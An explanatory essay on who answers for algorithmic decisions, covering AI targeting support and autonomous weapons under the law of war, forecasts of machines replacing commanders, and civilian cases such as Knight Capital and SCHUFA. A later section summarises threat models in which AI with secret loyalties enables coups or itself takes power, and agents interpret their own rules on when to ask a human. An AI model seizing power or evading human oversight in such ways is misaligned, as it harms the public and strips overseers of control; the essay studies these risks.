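# Algorithmic decisions in war, government and business, and who answers for them

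## How people and machines share a decision, and what the law of war requires

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that people used to make, or to advise the people who still make them. Lenders use it to score applicants, welfare offices to calculate debts, trading firms to place orders and armed forces to find targets. A person makes the final decision in some of these tasks, while the software acts alone in others. In either case, somebody may have to answer for the harm a decision does. The main written rules on attacks in war date from 1977 and are addressed to the people who plan an attack or decide on it.

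### One strike, step by step

An air strike comes at the end of a long series of decisions called the targeting process, which soldiers often call the kill chain. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute condense the published doctrine of several armed forces into four phases: setting the goals, finding targets and choosing the means to attack them, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result.

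Suppose an enemy is firing rockets at an air base from somewhere near a river town. The commander of the air campaign decides that stopping the rockets matters more this week than hitting bridges. Software plays little part in this first phase. The staff may have run a computer wargame beforehand, but Blanchard and Bruun think serious machine support for choosing aims at this level is mostly an aspiration.

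Software does far more in the second phase. Satellites, drones and intercepted calls yield more material than analysts can read, so a program goes through it first. It marks lorries in the images, links them to phones that were near earlier launches, and ranks a warehouse at the edge of the town first, with a confidence score of 85 per cent. An analyst studies the images and agrees that the building is probably a rocket store. Another program maps the houses around it, estimates how many people would be within the blast's reach at noon and at three in the morning, and suggests which bomb to use and when. An officer authorised to approve targets reads the file, consults a legal adviser and approves a strike for that night.

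In the third phase, a drone keeps the warehouse in view while the aircraft approaches, and software tracks every vehicle that comes and goes. Twenty minutes before the planned release, a minibus stops at the loading door. The software recognizes the type of vehicle, but the operator has to work out whether it carries fighters or a family looking for shelter, and can still call off the strike. If the strike goes ahead, the fourth phase begins. Software compares images from before and after to estimate the damage, while analysts decide whether the rockets are gone, whether civilians died, and whether the warehouse goes back on the list.

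In real operations, however, the phases overlap and run backwards, and several people in different places each make part of the decision. In the example, the choice to use force began with the commander's priorities, took shape when a program ranked one building above the others, and ended with the release of a bomb.

### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

The programs in this example are decision support systems, which is software that gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally makes the decision. Such systems have existed since the 1970s, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stop Saying "AI"*. The early ones relied on elaborate decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from large volumes of data, and their inputs can include video, radar, seismic readings, phone calls, emails and social media posts. Vendors also offer large language models to draft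 the briefings. These models are AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions and carry out tasks in words or code.

This change affects how far a user can check the output. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the law of war, commissioned a study of these tools from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel and published it with its own observations as *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. The ICRC notes that a system of fixed rules always gives the same output for the same input, so a user can predict and explain it. A trained system labels an object a missile because it resembles the missiles in its training data, and its answer is probabilistic. Such a system can also fail in ways its testers did not anticipate, and an enemy will try to make it fail.

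An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. If the imagined strike used one, the commander would send up an armed drone with instructions to destroy any rocket lorry inside a ten-kilometre square during the next two hours. The commander would decide the type of target, the area and the period, and the drone's software would choose which lorry to attack, where and when. With decision support, a person makes those specific choices. An autonomous weapon does not need AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

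If the drone's software mistakes a baker's van for a rocket lorry, the drone attacks the van unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore look for limits on area, duration and target type for the weapon, and for a user who can challenge, correct or disregard the advisory software's output.

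A person's role in a decision is often described by their position relative to a loop. A human in the loop must approve each action, a human on the loop can stop it, and a human out of the loop has no part in it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), written for members of the US Congress, matches these positions respectively to the semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous categories in Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons. In the imagined strike on the warehouse, the human is in the loop. In the drone's two-hour hunt, the human is out of the loop, or on it if somebody watches the video and is ready to stop the drone.

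Contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not forbid lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service interprets this to mean that a commander can meet the standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The directive also requires testing to give sufficient confidence that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time, area and other limits the commander intended.

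These positions are shifting. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to Bloomberg News's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine says humans currently initiate actions, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move humans from in the loop to on the loop, though the passage is in a chapter about the future. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output and keeps commanders responsible. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. President Trump ordered an updated directive in June, as AP reported in *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Officials were still revising it in September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile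 privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of Washington Post reporting.

The definition of an autonomous weapon is disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software which merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as an autonomous weapon, whatever drone or missile carries out the strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update. CSIS has a point, because the ordinary definition focuses on the drone or missile, even though much of the choosing may have happened earlier.

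### When approval becomes a formality

The same equipment can either recommend or decide. The Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires. The switch between these modes is visible, but software that only recommends can come to decide in effect without anyone changing a setting.

One reason is that software can propose targets faster than people can properly review them. If six officers each review proposed targets for ten hours a day, they have 60 hours between them. They can spend an hour on each target if analysts propose 60 a day, but only three minutes if software proposes 1,200. The officers still have the authority to refuse a target, but much less time to find a reason to. Armed forces buy these systems partly for their speed. Holland Michel cites estimates that searching for and analysing a target could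 take minutes instead of hours, and that some processes could take seconds instead of minutes. The ICRC observes that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised technique for reducing civilian casualties.

Lack of information does similar damage. In the imagined strike, one person could question the link between the lorries and the earlier launches, and another could question the estimate of people nearby. A more complex system can combine all of these steps into a single recommendation to strike a particular building with a particular bomb at a particular hour. An officer who sees only the recommendation can no longer test its parts and can only decide whether to trust the system.

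Many people accept a machine's output without checking it enough. This tendency is called automation bias, and researchers have tested it in experiments. The ICRC warns that over-reliance is more likely when the output fits what the user already expects. For example, an officer who has spent a week looking for rockets by the river is likely to be convinced when the system flags a warehouse there. Blanchard and Bruun write that when haste and this bias combine, the operator may end up passively approving whatever the system recommends, so that the decision support system works as a de facto autonomous weapon.

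Using less software does not always mean fewer mistakes. Commanders have to weigh information from all available sources, and a program may find a school that a tired analyst missed. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that automated checks against public maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. Whether the tool helps depends on how an armed force uses it. The ICRC asks for outputs that users can understand and challenge, a second source to check them against, and enough time to deliberate. The imagined officers with three minutes per target would probably have none of these.

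### The three rules of attack

The law of war imposes duties on the people who plan and approve a strike, but it does not set a minimum number of minutes for the decision. Most of these duties appear in *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (text published by the ICRC), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

The rule of distinction, stated in general terms in Article 48 of the Protocol, is that attacks may be directed only at fighters and military objects. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse that held rockets last month may therefore be a civilian building today.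 In case of doubt, Article 50 treats a person as a civilian, and Article 52 presumes that a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not serving the enemy's military action.

If the score of 85 per cent is accurate, about fifteen of every hundred buildings with that score are not rocket stores. The Protocol sets no percentage at which doubt ends, so the score cannot determine whether the presumption still protects the warehouse.

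Proportionality is the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Articles 51 and 57 set out the rule and require the advantage to be "concrete and direct". The test concerns what the planners expected, given the information available beforehand, so the number of civilians a strike kills does not by itself determine whether it was lawful.

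Article 57 requires precautions in attack, which means doing everything feasible to verify a target and spare civilians. Planners must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. If two targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians less. These duties continue after an attack is approved, and those in charge must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

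Each rule contains something to count and something to judge. For the strike on the warehouse, the division looks roughly like this:

| Rule | What software can count or estimate | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) | How closely the building and its traffic resemble known rocket stores | Whether the building contributes to the enemy's military action now, and whether the remaining doubt protects it |
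| Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) | How many people are likely to be within reach of the blast at each hour | Whether the expected deaths are excessive for the advantage of destroying these rockets |
| Precautions (Article 57) | The age of the latest image, the number of sources, the blast radius of each available bomb | Whether more checking is feasible, and whether the minibus is a reason to stop |

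Numerical estimates help a planner least in judging proportionality. A program can estimate that a strike on a rocket store would kill nine people at noon and two at night, which is a good reason to wait for night. It cannot calculate from those figures whether two deaths would be excessive relative to the military advantage of destroying the rockets, because lives and rockets have no common unit. Someone could write an exchange rate into the software, but that person would be making the judgement in advance, without knowing which building would be struck or on what day.

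The ICRC holds that humans must make these legal determinations and that technical indicators can never replace them. It accepts that commanders may use computer analysis, but considers that relying on a single output to decide whether an object is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the law. Blanchard and Bruun find broad agreement that people may rely on automated tools within limits. Those limits are not yet settled. Users of an autonomous weapon make their assessment before activating it and need to foresee whether that assessment will hold until the attack, whereas users of decision support make theirs after seeing the machine's answer.

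Article 36 also requires states to determine, long before any strike, whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This duty clearly covers autonomous weapons. It is less clear whether it covers decision support systems, though the ICRC argues for a review when the software is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons.

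By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The US, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. Customary law still binds these states. It consists of rules that arise from the general practice of states when they accept that practice as law. According to the ICRC's casebook, customary rules on the conduct of hostilities exist alongside the Protocol and cover both wars between states and internal wars. In the ICRC's numbered list of customary rules, distinction begins at Rule 1, proportionality is Rule 14 and precautions begin at Rule 15. A state outside the treaty can still dispute whether customary law matches the treaty's exact wording, for example on how much doubt about a house's military use protects it from attack.

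Four parties may be held responsible when a decision shaped by a machine leads to wrongful harm, although some lawyers fear an accountability gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible. The operator who approved or launched a wrongful attack may be personally guilty of a crime. The commander may be liable for ordering it or, under the doctrine of command responsibility, for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. The state may owe compensation for what its armed forces did. The supplier of the software may face claims under national law if a defect in its product contributed to the harm.

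## Will machines assist decision-makers or replace them?

An operator or a commander can fairly answer for a strike only if they had a real part in deciding on it. Since at least 2017, soldiers, economists and political scientists have disagreed about how large that part will be. The mildest forecast is that AI will advise the people who run armies and governments, while those people keep making the decisions. Some writers expect machines to make most decisions in battle because people are too slow. A few extend that forecast to the decisions of ministers and presidents, and to the decision to go to war.

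A machine can take over three parts of a decision. It can gather information, for example by sorting satellite images. It can recommend an action, such as striking one warehouse before the others. It can hold the authority to act, so that its output takes effect unless somebody stops it. People who promise that a human will always decide usually mean that a human will keep this authority. But a machine that gathers the information determines what the decision-maker sees, so a person can lose most of their influence over a decision even while keeping the authority to make it.

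### The argument from competition

The case for replacement starts from a model of combat by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, in which each side repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts (the OODA loop). According to *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026), military thinkers have traditionally linked advantage to going through this cycle faster and more skilfully than the enemy.

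According to this argument, the side that finishes its decision cycle sooner tends to win, because it acts while the other is still working out what has happened. Sensors and networks are already fast, so human thought is the slowest part of the cycle. One side therefore removes people from some of its decisions. Its rival can no longer keep up and does the same, whether or not it wants to. The first side then loses its lead and looks for another decision to automate. Fear of being slower is enough to keep both sides automating, even if neither believes that machines decide better.

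John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of the AI company SparkCognition, made this case in a 2017 article, "On Hyperwar". It depicted swarms of weapons fighting in real time without human decisions, as C4ISRNET reported in *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017). In a later book extract, *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting to the reality*, they define hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from Boyd's loop. People would give broad instructions, and machines would then make thousands of decisions with no further input. Allen and Husain argue that people tire and can attend to only so much, while an army can copy software cheaply. In *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, Husain adds that an enemy with a much slower loop would be unable to respond.

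Some Chinese military writers had reached a similar view. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, a study for a Washington research institute, found that they expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, when the human mind can no longer keep pace with combat. Commanders would then move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", keeping ultimate authority without taking part in each decision. These writers followed American programmes closely and feared falling a generation behind, the kind of fear the argument from competition depends on. Kania also stresses that their thinking was at an early stage and that some of them warned against expecting too much of AI.

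The argument is strongest where seconds decide the outcome, as in defence against an incoming missile. Husain's example is a simulated dogfight in 2020, in which an algorithm clearly beat a human F-16 pilot. A dogfight has an obvious enemy and aim, but an officer deciding whether a warehouse still holds rockets has neither, and may gain more from another hour of watching than from a faster answer. Husain also had a commercial interest, since his company was developing AI for autonomous aircraft. Johnson (2022) uses Boyd's own ideas to criticise automating his loop. Boyd put great weight on orientation, the stage at which a commander makes sense of a new situation, and Johnson argues that this draws on human perception, emotion and rules of thumb. If a force has misread the situation, a faster loop only makes it act on the mistake sooner.

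### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, use economics to argue the opposite, that AI will make people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the available data, so it covers recognising a lorry in an image as well as forecasting where the lorry will go. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to increase the demand for judgement, just as cheaper bread leads people to buy more butter.

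As a simplified example, suppose software gives a probability *p* that a building is a rocket store. Let *B* be the value of destroying a real rocket store and *C* the harm of striking a civilian building. Leaving the law aside, a strike is worthwhile on average only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, so *p* must exceed *C*/(*B* + *C*). If the harm of a mistake is three times the value of a success, the threshold is 75 per cent, and a probability of 85 per cent is enough. If the harm is nine times the value, the threshold is 90 per cent, and the same probability is too low. Better software can improve the estimate of *p*, but a person has to choose *B* and *C*.

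That person can sometimes choose in advance. If the same values suit a large number of cases, a commander can set them once and let the machine act on them, which concentrates authority at the top. If the values depend on the details of each case, somebody has to judge each prediction as it arrives, and that person may be quite junior. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect the division of labour to depend on the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgement:

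| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goal** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

They place most military operations towards the lower right. An enemy also has good reason to keep them there. Once the enemy learns what the software predicts well, it can change its behaviour, feed the software false data, or use disinformation to confuse the people who interpret the output.

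*Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs* (Cummings, Roff and colleagues, 2018), published by the London policy institute Chatham House, had already made a narrower forecast. Its introduction calls it "safe to assume" that AI will not replace people at the top level of decision-making, because human-level AI seemed decades or perhaps centuries away and people were unwilling to hand responsibility to machines. It predicts that AI will change what leaders know and how quickly they have to decide.

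### The forecasts in 2026

Presidents and ministers still decide whether to go to war, so the Chatham House forecast has held at the top. Lower down, change has come faster than the forecast, which put truly autonomous weapons some distance away. By 2026, according to *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), autonomous drones were an important part of Ukraine's defence, and AI-supported target selection had reportedly helped the US hit an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in a short time. The technical half of the Chatham House reasoning is also much weaker now. Humans keep their role at the top mainly because leaders do not want to give it up.

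Goldfarb and Lindsay's forecast is harder to check against events. It assumes that machines predict and people judge, a division of labour that is becoming less clear. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, attributes this to agents built on large language models, which plan a series of steps, use other software as tools, check the results and repeat until they reach the goal. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon promised to develop agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". There is little public evidence of how far armed forces already use agents to combine battlefield data, but Davidovic expects this use to grow, because agents suit the work and businesses already use them for similar tasks, such as detecting bank fraud.

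In one of her examples, a commander says that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks the system to find the right one. Older software could search only for things its programmers had anticipated. An agent could turn the request into a search, send another sensor where the picture is poor, and detect that three cameras recorded a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes.

An AI agent makes choices that people used to make. It decides when it has enough evidence and when to ask a human, and it may even interpret the rule that tells it when to ask. It breaks the commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as conditions change. Because it stores a record of earlier events, it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer. The observer then cannot easily tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's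 terms, an agent that ranks its own smaller goals is already exercising some judgement, even if a person set the main goal.

Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents to combine data or manage a battle when lives are at stake, now or in the foreseeable future. She does not extend this to all military agents. She bases her conclusion on the minimum standard that human judgement must be part of the explanation of why a particular target was hit.

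Davidovic uses an example from criminal justice to argue that a person's final approval of a strike is not enough. A police officer gives a prosecutor evidence against a suspect but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi, and the prosecutor charges an innocent person. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission explains the error. This is a good argument, but it is less decisive against agents in particular, because human staff have always chosen what commanders see. However, an investigator can question the officer and a court can punish him, whereas an agent cannot answer for leaving out a vital fact.

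Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic. She wants governments to rely less on human approval as a safeguard, test these systems more thoroughly, and build in some controls that no language model interprets. Her position is awkward, because she is planning for the use of systems that she thinks nobody can justify using. Her proposals may still be more useful than a rule that requires little more than a signature.

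### AI and the decision to go to war

Most of this debate concerns how armed forces fight, but a project based at the Australian National University studies how AI could affect the decision to start fighting. *Computer says, “war”*, by project leaders Erskine and Miller (2026), describes two ways this could happen. A state could delegate self-defence to an automated system, whose response to a cyberattack or an encounter at sea might start a war. Or leaders could make the decision themselves but rely on software for predictions and recommendations. The project groups the resulting problems under four "complications".

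One concern is that machines displace human judgement, on which deterrence depends. States try to read each other's fears and signals, and they assume a person on the other side is doing the same. Ashley Deeks imagines a clash between autonomous underwater vehicles that leads to war partly because one of them cannot recognise a warning shot.

People who use the software may also defer to it and, over time, lose the skill to decide without it. The project's contributors disagree about how serious this is. Renic thinks reliance on such systems stops leaders from developing the moral and political wisdom that decisions about war require. Vold thinks the software could help tired or emotional commanders reason better, for instance by narrowing and ranking their options.

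Opacity is the third problem. Other states and a country's own citizens expect a government to justify going to war, and it may be unable to do so if it does not understand the AI output it relied on. After an unjust war, investigators usually work from minutes and other records of the decision. Logan fears AI will replace parts of that documented process, and suggests borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law to assign responsibility when records are missing.

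The last complication, Erskine and Davis argue, is that as these systems spread through a government, they could weaken its ability to learn and make it less responsive to criticism from abroad. The government might then be less likely to respect international limits on the use of force.

Erskine and Miller call the direct use of AI in decisions to go to war "imminent and inevitable", but acknowledge that their proposal is speculative. Their evidence is mostly indirect. AI already contributes to intelligence analysis, contractors have reportedly tested systems that predict attacks, and technology companies market models to defence agencies. These developments make it likely that AI will advise on decisions to go to war, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a state would let a machine start one.

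Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that states can resist the pressure to automate. Automatic retaliation could strengthen deterrence by making a response more certain, but Erskine and Miller find very little interest in it anywhere. The US, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in 2024. As far as the public record shows, language models have played leaders in nuclear crises only in researchers' simulations.

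These promises cover only authority, not the other two functions. The US has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals. Erskine and Miller point out that each could build its own AI system, so a president in a crisis might receive several conflicting machine assessments with little time to compare them. The president would still make the decision, but might be unable to understand or check any of the advice.

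### When nobody is left to refuse

People in a chain of command can also refuse orders. A soldier can decline to fire on a crowd, and a civil servant can decline to draw up a list of political opponents. If enough people refuse, the order fails. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and that this dependence spreads power through society. Sufficiently advanced AI could end that dependence by letting a leader replace these people with systems loyal to one person. The leader would then no longer need to win supporters for a coup, and strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force. The report also covers systems with secret loyalties, and small groups that gain exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

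All of this assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and cyberattack, and machines that can replace soldiers. The proposed safeguards include independent audits, several suppliers for military AI, and a rule that no single person may direct enough military systems to stage a coup. Davidson and his co-authors accept a real risk that a powerful leader could remove the safeguards first. They reply that no leader could remove every safeguard alone, and that some leaders may never attempt a coup unless they see a clear opportunity. This is plausible where courts and legislatures still function, but less reassuring where they do not. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *AI-enabled coups*, adds that a leader who relies on AI to seize power cannot easily use people to control the AI, which could let it take power for itself.

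People could lose their influence without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As machines become cheaper and better at one task after another, that need shrinks, and so does people's influence. The paper quotes Critch and Russell's version of the competition argument for business, in which companies automate to work faster and then prefer to deal with other automated companies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection has some force, because a society whose institutions are decaying might struggle to keep building advanced AI. But there is little sign of an interruption so far.

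If AI does take over the work of officials, one response is to build software that can refuse orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in high-stakes roles such as government should obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law and refuse illegal orders from the people they serve. Davidson and his co-authors likewise want developers to require their systems to follow the law.

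This approach would work best for clear prohibitions, such as when an agent refuses to falsify an election count. It is much harder to apply to rules that require judgement, such as proportionality. Somebody would have to decide how the agent interprets such rules, and a government that controls the agent could supply its own interpretation. An agent designed only to follow the law would also carry out lawful but cruel orders, which a human official can refuse.

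### What the public accepts

Public opinion may limit how far governments go in using military AI. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos put questions written by Jungherr and colleagues to 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the UK and the US. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". Three uses did not involve lethal force: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

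People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones and rated the fully autonomous defence system lowest. Its average rating fell below the middle of the 1-to-7 scale only in the UK, where it was 3.89. (The midpoint is 4, though Jungherr and colleagues give it as 3.5 in one passage.) Most people were fairly comfortable with machines that gather information or recommend targets, but less comfortable with machines that decide on their own to kill.

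General attitudes to AI predicted support for its military use better than moral objections to autonomous weapons did. Each additional point on the scale of AI's perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for hawkish views on military force. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions had almost no relation to support for the six uses overall, though it clearly predicted lower support for the autonomous defence system. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. The researchers suggest that some respondents may fear what rival states will do with the technology, which would mean that the argument from competition also influences public opinion. A single survey cannot confirm that explanation. The survey may also overstate tolerance for autonomous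 weapons, because the question described a defensive system. The researchers think moral objections would probably have mattered more if it had described an attack.

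## Automated decisions in business and welfare: Knight Capital, SCHUFA and Robodebt

Courts and regulators have ruled on far more automated decisions in civilian life than in war. At Knight Capital, an American trading firm, software placed stock orders without anyone approving them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated credit scores, and banks formally decided whether to lend. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a government department used software to calculate welfare debts and demanded repayment with very little checking by staff.

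None of these three systems required advanced AI. Knight's software and Robodebt followed rules that people had written, and the central step in Robodebt was a division that a clerk could do by hand. SCHUFA's score was a statistical prediction based on how similar people had behaved in the past. It resembles the trained systems that rank targets but is simpler, and lawyers can dispute whether it counts as AI.

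### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unwanted trades

In 2012 Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Some of its orders passed through a router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, settled its case against Knight with an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which traces the router's failure back to 2003.

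In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function of the router, but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. It no longer did, but this caused no harm while the function stayed off.

In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody else checked the work, and no written procedure required it.

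When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending small orders however many shares Knight had already traded. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks in roughly 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold without owning. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

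Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. From about 8.01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a very large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not show that limit, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not block an order.

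Technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg then started on those servers too.

Knight's employees were on the loop, since they could watch the system and had the authority to disconnect it. But they had no procedure for deciding when to do so, and one of their interventions made matters worse. A supervisor can only help if they understand a fault before the machine does much damage, which was unrealistic at 1,500 trades a second. An automatic limit would have protected Knight better than a more attentive employee.

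US law already required such a limit. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010 for brokers that trade directly on an exchange. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

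Knight had several controls on orders entering the router, but none compared those orders with the ones coming out. It had set position limits for some trading groups but had not connected any firm-wide limit to a mechanism that could stop trading. It had also missed a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

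The chief executive's March 2012 certificate was also defective. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls themselves complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error but still treated it as a violation.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced that it was the first case under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the trading loss. The order was directed only at the company, not at the chief executive or the technician who missed the eighth server.

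The SEC did not need to show that anyone at Knight had wanted or foreseen the trades. It called the violation wilful, but in US securities law this means only that the firm knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew it was breaking a rule. The market access rule had made the broker responsible for the software's behaviour before anything went wrong, so there was no accountability gap. The case was also simpler because the harm was financial and fell mostly on Knight, although other investors also traded at distorted prices. Knight was answering for its own router, so the case offers little guidance on the liability of outside suppliers, which is a bigger issue in war.

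### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

A bank that uses a credit score has a person or a procedure of its own between the score and the loan. The SCHUFA case concerned whether this step made the score mere advice under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, put their own view and contest the result. The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the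 software produces.

In July 2018 a woman applied to the German lender TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96 per cent, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". The bank refused the loan, though SCHUFA had no record of missed payments by her.

She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It described its methods in general terms but would not disclose the factors or their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. Banks, however, had long referred people in her position to SCHUFA. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, calls this arrangement "organised irresponsibility".

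She complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which sided with SCHUFA, and then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, to interpret Article 22. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*.

Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects the person. The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. To establish a significant effect, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score to decide whether to grant a loan, producing the score is itself an automated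 decision.

The Court looked for automation at the point where the agency produced the score, so having a bank employee handle the application afterwards does not avoid the ruling.

The Court was also concerned that applicants would face a gap in legal protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score, and the bank would be unable to, because it generally does not have the information. Under the ruling, this kind of scoring is prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies, and the Court left it to the German judges to examine whether German law provided a valid one.

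In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union also found that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated credit assessment works and why it produced its result. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment classed her as unable to afford it. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

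A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, since neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

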